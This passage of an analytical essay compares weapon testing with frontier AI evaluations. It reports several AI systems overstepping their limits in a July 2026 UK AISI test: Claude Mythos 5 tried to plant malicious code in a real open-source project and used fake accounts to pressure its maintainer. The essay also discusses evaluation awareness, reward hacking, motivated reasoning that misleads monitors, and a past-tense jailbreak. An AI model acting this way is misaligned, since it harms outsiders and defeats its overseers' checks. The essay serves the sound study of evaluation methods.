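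Low-rate production, the stage before full production, can also last a long time. In its report for 2019, the office called the accuracy of the F-35A fighter's gun "unacceptable". By then Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 400 F-35s of all versions, so the finding came too late to keep the fault out of aircraft already in service.

### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff to 30 and end its contractor support. In his memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he said redundant and non-essential functions were slowing the delivery of weapons to the troops. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

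Sources disagree about how many people worked in the office before the cut. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) gives 94 employees, and the posts listed by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) cites GAO for 126 authorised civilian posts. The cut therefore removed somewhere between two-thirds and three-quarters of the civilian posts. By January 2026 the number had risen to 45.

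The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Not all of the drop was due to the cuts, because some programmes had finished testing and others had ended or merged. But the remaining staff told GAO they each had more programmes than before, some in fields they did not know well. They named electronic warfare as one of the gaps in their expertise, which is worrying given how jamming affected Excalibur. The end of the support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

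Coverage was lowest for weapons on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such programs, and its staff feared the services would use the route to avoid operational tests.

There is a serious case for speed, but it does not support having fewer people to examine test and combat data. Hegseth said he wanted to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", meaning that troops may be safer with an imperfect weapon now than with a better one years later. If an enemy can defeat a guided shell in six weeks, a long test programme may also measure performance that will not last. These are reasons to test more quickly and more often, and to collect good data in combat, which also takes people. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions but might not affect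 safety, and GAO has not identified a faulty weapon that reached troops because of them.

It is also unclear how much the office had achieved before the cuts. No published study seems to compare test predictions with combat results for weapons developed before and after 1983. The Sparrow performed better in 1991 than in Vietnam, but its electronics, its crews and the radar aircraft supporting them had improved too. The Patriot went to war eight years after Congress created the office, and its crews still faced conditions that no one had tested. The office has found faults that the services might have missed or played down. That is a good reason to expect that it narrowed the gap, but it doesn't measure the effect.

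Such a study would need the office's past findings on each weapon. By 31 July 2026 the office had removed all of its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter to Hegseth from Senator Warren's office (2026). POGO has put copies online.

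## Pre-deployment evaluations of frontier AI compared with behaviour in use

AI developers can compare test results with behaviour in use much sooner than armed forces can, because people start using a model as soon as it is released and the developer can record what it does. But few such comparisons are public, and how to interpret them depends on what the test was meant to estimate.

Some evaluations estimate useful ability, such as how often a model can fix a fault in a program. If the estimate is too high, customers pay for poor work. Other evaluations estimate dangerous ability, such as whether a model could break into a company's network. Underestimates do more harm here than overestimates, and the model's average result matters less than the best result anyone could get from it. Evaluations of conduct estimate how often the model will deceive users, exceed its instructions or otherwise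 misbehave. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also separates tests of what models can do from tests of whether they will misbehave. A model may be able to break into a network and never do so unasked, so a test of ability can't replace a test of conduct.

### Useful ability: passing tests and doing the job

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a fault and writes a change to the code, called a patch. An automated grader then runs tests on the patched program, and the model's score is the share of problems it solves.

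The maintainers who decide which changes a project accepts care whether code is readable and whether it breaks something else, as well as whether it passes the tests. In a comparison from March 2026, four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68 percent of them. Maintainers' decisions evidently vary, so the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent. A model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50 percent.

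Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automated scores, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would have failed the review. Some of the rejected patches were only untidy, while others broke other code or did not fix the fault. The grader seldom rejected good patches, and a check of 27 problems found only one where it had. Other benchmarks may reject good patches more often, since OpenAI warns that tests written for one particular change can reject other valid solutions.

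The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would read the maintainer's comments and try again. A model that could do the same might close much of the gap, so the results are better evidence that the score should not be taken at face value than that the models lack the underlying ability.

The gap can also change quickly. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses real paid freelance projects to measure how often an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 percent. By November 2026 the best score had risen more than sixteenfold, to the 41.3 percent Anthropic reported for its new Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic also reported about 21 percent each for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

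An employer who used the 2025 result to judge a model from late 2026 would have been far too pessimistic. The maintainers' review has the same weakness, because all five of its models date from 2024 and 2025. In that review, acceptance rates rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. Among only the models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4 points a year, with a margin of error several times as large.

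### Dangerous ability: when testers find too little

A tester who fails to get a model to do something dangerous has shown only that it failed with those instructions, those tools and that number of tries. Suppose a model can carry out an attack in 2 percent of attempts. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − 0.98<sup>n</sup>

Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of completing a harmful task on each independent try. A tester who tries 10 times will see no success about 82 percent of the time and may conclude that the model can't do the task, even though a criminal who tries 200 times has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

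The software around a model affects its score too. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. The standard result alone would have suggested that nearly a third of the test was beyond the model. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure dangerous ability, but a standard setup can also understate what a model can do on tests that do.

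A test can also be too easy to show the limit of a model's ability. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran the model on just 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set an upper bound from the results. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

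Testers remove obstacles to avoid underestimating a model. UK AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report*. Most customers never get a model in that state, so the test may overstate what they could do. This bias is sensible if the purpose is to find the worst case, but it means the result is not a forecast of how often ordinary users will cause harm.

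### Conduct: forecasts from past conversations

Developers usually test a model's behaviour with prompts they have written or selected to provoke failures. These prompts can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen among millions of ordinary conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to forecast that frequency directly. They had access to about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from users who had agreed to this use.

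The researchers took real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about its use of tools. The share of bad replies was their forecast of the rate after release. Once the new model was released, they ran the same graders on its real conversations and compared the two rates.

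They compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. One used OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of difficult prompts from real users and cover only the categories of forbidden content. The other assumed that the new model would misbehave at the same rate as the old one.

The rate of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92 percent), while the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54 percent). Guessing would do at least as well as the simulation only about one time in 600. The difficult prompts came from real traffic, but they did little better than chance because OpenAI had picked them for being difficult.

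The size of the rate was harder to predict. The table shows the number of categories in which the simulation forecast the rate for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, more accurately than each alternative.

| How much the real rate changed | Closer than the difficult prompts | Closer than assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 4 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| By less | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
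| All categories | 6 of 9 | 11 of 20 |

Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming no change. Williams and colleagues point out that it did better where the rate really changed, which is where a forecast is most useful. But a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, so it can't trust the simulation only in those cases. The correct directional forecasts help because they show that the simulation picks up real changes, but a developer who wants to know the actual rate should still treat each number with caution.

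The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause of the large errors, the researchers repeated the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4's own users. This removed the effect of changes in what people asked, but the large errors mostly remained, so the main cause was a difference between the simulated software and the real product. With a perfect copy of the product's software, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even with 1.3 million conversations, the simulation, like the AIM-9J's trials, was inaccurate where its conditions differed from real use in ways that affected the results.

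Some of these errors are probably correctable, and OpenAI says it has since fixed a mismatch in how it generated the replies. Rare failures are a harder problem because a sample may miss them entirely. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but a model that handles a billion conversations will produce about 100 such failures. OpenAI therefore recommends traditional tests for rare but severe risks, and simulation for the range of problems likely to occur in ordinary use.

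The forecasts also leave out business customers, conversations with attached files and the coding tool Codex. In Codex, the model works as an agent that edits files, runs programs and sends requests over a network, often hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another model generate plausible tool responses, using copies of the files and records of earlier sessions. When they asked GPT-5.4 to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The simulation was therefore realistic enough that a model could not tell it from real use, but forecasts for agents still have to be compared with what the agents do after release.

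Outsiders can run a weaker version using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. OpenAI calculates that with about 100,000 replies, testers have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that happens three times in 100,000. An independent tester could therefore get a rough idea of the more common failures without the developer's records.

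### Training that raises the score

A developer that sees a bad result will normally train the model to do better, and a better score on the next test may then reflect that training more than the model's behaviour in use. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the same test to about zero, even though the training situations were very different from the test.

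An outsider who saw only the test scores could not tell these two improvements apart. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, makes the more general point that companies report scores on various tests of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as intended), but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. The experiment suggests that keeping some audits that look nothing like the training material would be a partial remedy. These audits would gradually become less informative if a developer repeatedly adjusted its training until their results also improved.

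### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition may change how the model behaves, so test results can improve when behaviour in use does not. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 10 percent of the time otherwise. If it recognises the test in 20 percent of runs, the tester will measure a misbehaviour rate of 8 percent. If a later version recognises the test in 95 percent of runs, the measured rate will fall to 0.5 percent, although the model will still misbehave 10 percent of the time when it does not think it is being tested.

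Testers measure a model's awareness of being tested mainly from text. They can give a model the record of a session and ask whether it came from a test or from real use, which shows whether the record contains enough clues to tell. They can also search the model's chain of thought, the working it writes before it answers, for remarks about being tested, or more broadly for "metagaming", which is reasoning about who will check or grade the answer. Williams and colleagues used all of these measures on GPT-5.2, including on tests from OpenAI's system cards, the documents it publishes about a new model's abilities and risks.

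| Where the sessions came from | Identified as a test when asked | Chain of thought mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Scheming means secretly working against the people in charge, and reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a task to score well without doing the task as intended. The model recognised almost every traditional test, often from obvious clues such as an exam-style question or a request for a file with a standard name. It mistook 5.4 percent of real sessions for tests, and some of those sessions came from people doing homework or trying out the model for themselves.

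The middle column of percentages is much lower than the first, so a model that could recognise a test often wrote nothing about it. It may not have considered whether it was being tested, or it may have done so without writing it down. A search of the chain of thought cannot distinguish these cases, so it gives only a minimum for how often models consider the possibility. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can test more directly by suppressing the internal signals associated with being tested and seeing whether the model misbehaves more.

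Simulated use seems to avoid most of the problem because the conversations came from real users. Its rates of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use on all three measures. Tests of severe misbehaviour by agents don't have this advantage, since they usually need an invented situation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models up to July, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. UK AISI found that newer Claude models refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier ones, but could not rule out that this was because they recognised the test.

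### The July 2026 incident

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI was testing whether models could find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. The models had real internet access, and some of them used it to target people and organisations unconnected to the test. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed, and UK AISI knows of no real-world harm.

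UK AISI's technical report, as quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, records 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two tasks. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 35 percent.

The rate should not be applied to ordinary customers, because Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off and the testers had accidentally set tasks with no apparent solution. Cyber Daily reports that these tasks pushed the models towards more extreme methods. UK AISI had also not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear at the time that a model with alignment training needed to be told. But customers also set impossible tasks by mistake and forget to state limits that seem obvious.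 The incident began as a test of ability and accidentally became a test of conduct. Because it involved real people, it was closer in that respect to ordinary use than most deliberate tests of conduct are.

Anthropic found similar behaviour in incidents of its own, including reckless actions in pursuit of a task and a tendency to disregard evidence that the internet was real. Earlier tests had shown milder forms of both, which Anthropic described in system cards, but it considers the incidents more serious than anything it reported there.

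### What happened when UK AISI replayed it

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how UK AISI recreated the incident in a simulation with no internet access. During a long task, the software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary, because the full record becomes too long for the model to process. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it about the situation.

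After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when the researchers let it continue, it went on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. They then added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Of the other six models in this experiment, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic, when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. The mismatch is still a serious problem for any test that asks a model what it would do or whether an action is wrong, because correct answers did not predict what the same model did during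 a long task.

The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was limited to one unusual case. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for the runs where it did not, the main reason in its chain of thought.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
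| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but it probably doesn't mean the same thing for both. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult, so it might attack more often where attacking was easier. A low rate of misbehaviour can reflect a lack of ability, and the rate may rise if the next model is more capable and no better behaved.

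Awareness of the test could have distorted the figures in both directions. A model that thinks its targets are imaginary may attack them more freely than it would real ones. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought included a statement that its tool responses were fabricated. This makes its 32 percent figure hard to interpret, though the attacks were still outside its instructions. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may hold back. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs, but recognised the test's purpose 45 percent of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Later Claude models recognised it much more often and also attacked much less.

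Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about how to explain that improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either better training or evaluation awareness could account for it. Järviniemi and colleagues don't rule out better training, but say they can't confidently credit it for the improvement. Their caution seems right, because awareness and good behaviour rose together in the same models. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need scenarios that the newer models don't recognise as tests, or records of what those models do in comparable real tasks.

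UK AISI advises developers not to dismiss an attack in a simulation when the model has written that nothing is real. In the July incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the maintainer as simulated, on poor evidence, but the maintainer was a real person. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models used on this question, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning but acknowledge that their evidence about its cause is indirect. Such reasoning also weakens monitoring after release, because a monitor that reads the chain of thought may accept a false explanation.

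### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report draws on many tests to conclude that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. It argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment present in all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring would probably limit harm from other kinds of misalignment.

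Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of their alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

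Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. They state that it removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions, and the review is critical enough to make that believable. But they did not rerun the tests, so their agreement is a judgement about Anthropic's evidence, not an independent measurement.

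Their reason for agreeing relies heavily on estimates of ability. METR's own tests in June had failed to find an upper bound for Mythos 5, one of the main models in the report. In November METR published a separate review of the risk that AI could speed up AI research, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much greater access to Anthropic's data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

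## The argument from weapon tests to AI evaluations, premise by premise

Several papers have drawn lessons for AI from military systems, usually about how far people should rely on automation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the Army's Patriot air-defence system with the Navy's Aegis. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* uses the Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003 as its example. The Army had given the batteries a good deal of autonomy because it expected heavy missile attacks, and when those did not come, the crews were in no position to question the sensor data. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, comes closer to the subject of testing. It points out that no military would field a fighter jet without rigorous flight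 tests, and calls for similar rigour with AI that helps commanders make decisions.

*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) applies weapon testing to frontier models directly. It recommends that the US military and intelligence agencies put a model through developmental tests in a controlled setting, then through operational tests in which the model has a real opportunity and incentive to misbehave. This proposal treats weapon testing as a method worth copying. None of these works appears to argue from the failures of weapon tests to doubts about AI evaluations, so the version below is a reconstruction:

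1. AI evaluators, like weapon testers, infer how a system will behave in use from how it behaves in tests.
2. With some weapons this inference failed badly, even though the testers were experts.
3. The causes of those failures have counterparts in AI.
4. Nothing in AI testing removes those causes.

Therefore, evaluations alone do not justify high confidence about how a model will behave after release.

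### Is it the same inference?

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of a model that correctly answers 60 percent of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. A tester can predict that the model will do about as well on other questions from the same set, but predicting how much it would help in a real attack also requires assuming that the questions are a good substitute for real tasks. Planners made the same kind of assumption when they treated a shot at a drone as a substitute for a shot at a MiG. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the difference between AI models' test results and their behaviour in the real world an "evaluation gap".

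The argument compares two kinds of testing, so it would apply equally to a model that only books flights. Some researchers reject comparisons between AI and weapons altogether, but this does not damage the argument. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects to parallels with the nuclear arms race partly because AI "is not a weapon itself" and mostly supports or automates other work.

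A more awkward difference is that weapon testers want a high score, while people who test a model for dangerous abilities hope for a low one. The Sparrow did worse in combat than in tests. If dangerous abilities followed the same pattern, criminals would get less out of a model than testers did, and the tests would overstate the danger. The weapon cases therefore give more reason to doubt tests of useful ability, conduct and safeguards, where a worse result in use means more harm. The reason to doubt tests of dangerous ability has to be different, mainly the chance that some user will find a better way to use the model than the testers did.

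Weapon engineers also had evidence besides test results. GAO's auditors could confirm the cause of the Patriot's clock error by reading the program. Nobody can read a frontier model's billions of numerical weights in that way, although researchers can identify some of its internal signals. The case for an AI model's safety therefore depends more on test results than the case for a missile's reliability did.

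### How much the weapon cases prove

The failures are well established, at least for Vietnam, and the Air Force's own historians acknowledge them. Duddy (2025), in *FLASHBACK*, calls the performance and reliability of American air-to-air missiles there "significantly sub-standard". But a few bad cases show only that expert testing can fail, not how often it does. Experts also make mistakes with bridges and medicines, and most people reasonably trust both.

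To be 95 percent confident, from test results alone, that a new weapon will perform roughly as predicted, a buyer would need evidence that about 19 in 20 tested weapons have done so. Nobody has compiled a record of how often tested weapons perform as predicted, and AI evaluations are too new to have a long track record. The selected cases can't show that AI evaluations will usually mislead, but the people who rely on those evaluations can't point to a record of success either.

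A defender of the weapon testers could also say that their tests measured something else, such as how the Sparrow would do against bombers, and that officials misapplied the results. This is partly right, and it shifts some of the blame to the officials. But people can misapply AI test results too. A developer might test whether a model refuses harmful requests typed into a chat window, and a customer might take the good result as evidence that the model is safe to run as an agent with access to company files.

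The argument therefore depends less on how many weapons failed than on whether the causes of their failure are present in AI.

### Which causes carry over

One cause of the gap, a change in conditions, has already appeared in military AI. In 2021 an Air Force general described an experimental target-recognition program that performed well in ideal conditions but failed after a small change. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that its real success rate was closer to 25 percent.

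Chatbot tests can also differ from ordinary use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from users. By a measure based on shared wording, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and only 0.057 to the real queries. Kaur cautions that the real queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the test prompts could still resemble what attackers type, and that there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

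Wear and poor storage, which ruined so many Sparrows, have no close counterpart in AI, because every copy of a model is identical and none deteriorates. The software around the model does change, including its tools, filters and instructions, and a mismatch in that software was the main source of the large errors in OpenAI's forecasts. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military accidents, uses the Patriot's failure at Dhahran to illustrate how the way armed forces buy and develop software can make it hard to correct weaknesses that appear only in the field. AI developers have an advantage here because they can update a model on their own servers for every user at once, while the corrected Patriot software took about ten days to reach Dhahran. They lose that advantage if people have downloaded the model and run it themselves.

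Users can also make the results better or worse. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) warns that scores for an algorithm alone leave out this effect. A programmer who checks an AI model's work, for example, will catch some mistakes that would get through if they stopped checking.

Adversaries are probably a bigger problem for AI than for precision weapons. Russian units could study Excalibur only when Ukrainian crews fired it at them, but anyone can practise attacks on a public chatbot, often for free, and post the successful ones online. Some attacks are very simple. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense, which can get round a model's safety training.

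The last cause is that the people scoring the tests have a stake in the results. AI developers run many of the tests on their own models and choose how to report them, and the denominators of their reported rates are as confusing as the Patriot's. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared selected claims of zero or near-zero rates. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. A reader can't compare these figures, and can't interpret a "0%" reported without the number of trials. The paper covers only one claim per developer, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents from developers found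 only one harm rate with both an exact number of failures and an exact number of trials.

A flattering score can still do harm years later. Breaking Defense reports on John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003. Much of the Patriot's software came from an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles, so it was biased towards firing. Army leaders and crews did not understand this, and they had little reason to question the system because its 1991 record was so celebrated.

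### What AI testers can do that missile testers could not

AI testing can remove some of these causes, so the claim that nothing in it does is too strong. A tester can take the same model the public will get and run it on real requests, which removes several of the differences between the test range and combat. AI tests can also use much larger samples. Crews tried to fire 331 Sparrows in more than three years of combat, while OpenAI replayed about 1.3 million conversations.

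AI testers can also sometimes learn more from each trial. A missile test records only a hit or a miss, but testers can sometimes calculate how likely a language model is to give a harmful answer, even if it doesn't give one during the test. A model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it refuses today might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated that probability for each request. For many of their tests, they calculated it from the probabilities the model assigns to its next words. As a set of requests grows, the highest probability of a harmful answer rises in a fairly regular way, so the ten highest probabilities in a small set can be used to forecast the highest in a much larger set.

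In one comparison, researchers used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000. For misuse, such as asking how to make a dangerous chemical, 86 percent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is a wide margin, but a tester who only counted harmful answers might have seen none and had no basis for a forecast. The method assumes that future requests will come from the same mix as the test requests and that attackers will not adapt. The weapon cases give reason to doubt these assumptions.

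Tests are also harder to repeat when people are part of the system. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* points out that most AI needs many test cases and that people can get through only a few. A company that can run a model a million times overnight still can't watch that many nurses or programmers decide whether to trust its answers.

Staged release helps with this, because a developer can watch how the model performs with a small group of real users before releasing it more widely. It works well for common failures but can miss rare ones. For example, a first stage of 10,000 uses has about a 10 percent chance of exposing a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses.

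Models may also cause some harm before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a capable misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". The July incident at UK AISI, in which models targeted outsiders during a test, supports the more general point that a test can itself be dangerous.

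### A test subject that can recognise the test

Unlike a Sparrow missile, a frontier model may behave differently when it is being tested. Besides biasing the result, evaluation awareness can make a large number of tests add very little information. If a model classifies its situation as a test early on and then follows one policy, such as refusing everything suspicious, its next 10,000 answers mostly repeat the information in the first few. Kaur argues formally that no number of tests can reveal more about the model's safety than that one policy does.

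*Assurance of Frontier AI* suggests hiding tests in realistic settings, as police do with bait cars, to catch a model that misbehaves when it detects no monitoring. This could work for a time, but if the developer trains the model on the results, the model may also learn to recognize such tests.

### Rare failures and the rule of three

A planner who buys missiles usually wants to know an average. About 100 test shots are enough to measure a hit rate near 50 percent to within 10 percentage points, whether the armed forces later fire 300 missiles or 30,000. But when a failure is so serious that it must never happen, the number of tests needed grows with the number of uses.

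Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and the tests are independent and drawn from the same mix of uses. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean result, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described it in 1983, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the underlying method to the 1930s.

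Suppose a developer tests a model 10,000 times, sees no failures and releases it for a million uses. The rule gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate, so the test result is compatible with up to about 300 expected failures over those million uses.

| Tests with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | about 5,700 |
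| 2,100 | 0.14% | about 1,400 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | about 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

AdvBench has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100. Even three million tests without a failure could not rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a rate of one failure per million uses. If a failure would be catastrophic, the developer might want 95 percent confidence that the chance of any failure in a million uses is below 5 percent. That would take about 58 million tests without a failure, or 58 for every use.

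These are upper bounds, and the true rate could be zero. But even if the true rate were 69 failures per million uses, a developer who ran 10,000 tests would see no failures about half the time.

Test prompts are seldom independent, which makes the problem worse. People often write many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. By a standard approximation that Kaur uses, 520 prompts in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, provide only about as much information as 150 independent prompts.

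The expected number of failures also depends on what testers count as a failure, so *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates it under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, a broader one adds any failure to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. The dispute over what counted as a Patriot intercept is a good reason to publish all three figures.

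*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a related rule for when to stop testing. As results come in, the tester updates an upper bound on the chance that the next input will reveal a failure not seen before, and stops when the bound falls below a chosen threshold. The method limits the risk of stopping too early, but only for inputs like those in the test.

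Skilled attackers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur imagines a team whose full campaign of attacks would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. To get as much evidence from a fixed list, a tester would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure, assuming that a dangerous model fails once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one half as often. But someone first has to measure the 90 percent figure by running the campaign on models known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says developers often build such models but almost never publish an attack team's success rate against them.

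### What the argument supports

The argument holds in a narrower form. Good evaluations can justify confidence about common failures in conditions like those tested. They can't by themselves justify high confidence that a model will never do something rare and disastrous, or that it will behave as well when users, software and attackers change. The history of the Sparrow and the Patriot also points to four practices that would make evaluations more trustworthy, and AI developers already follow parts of each.

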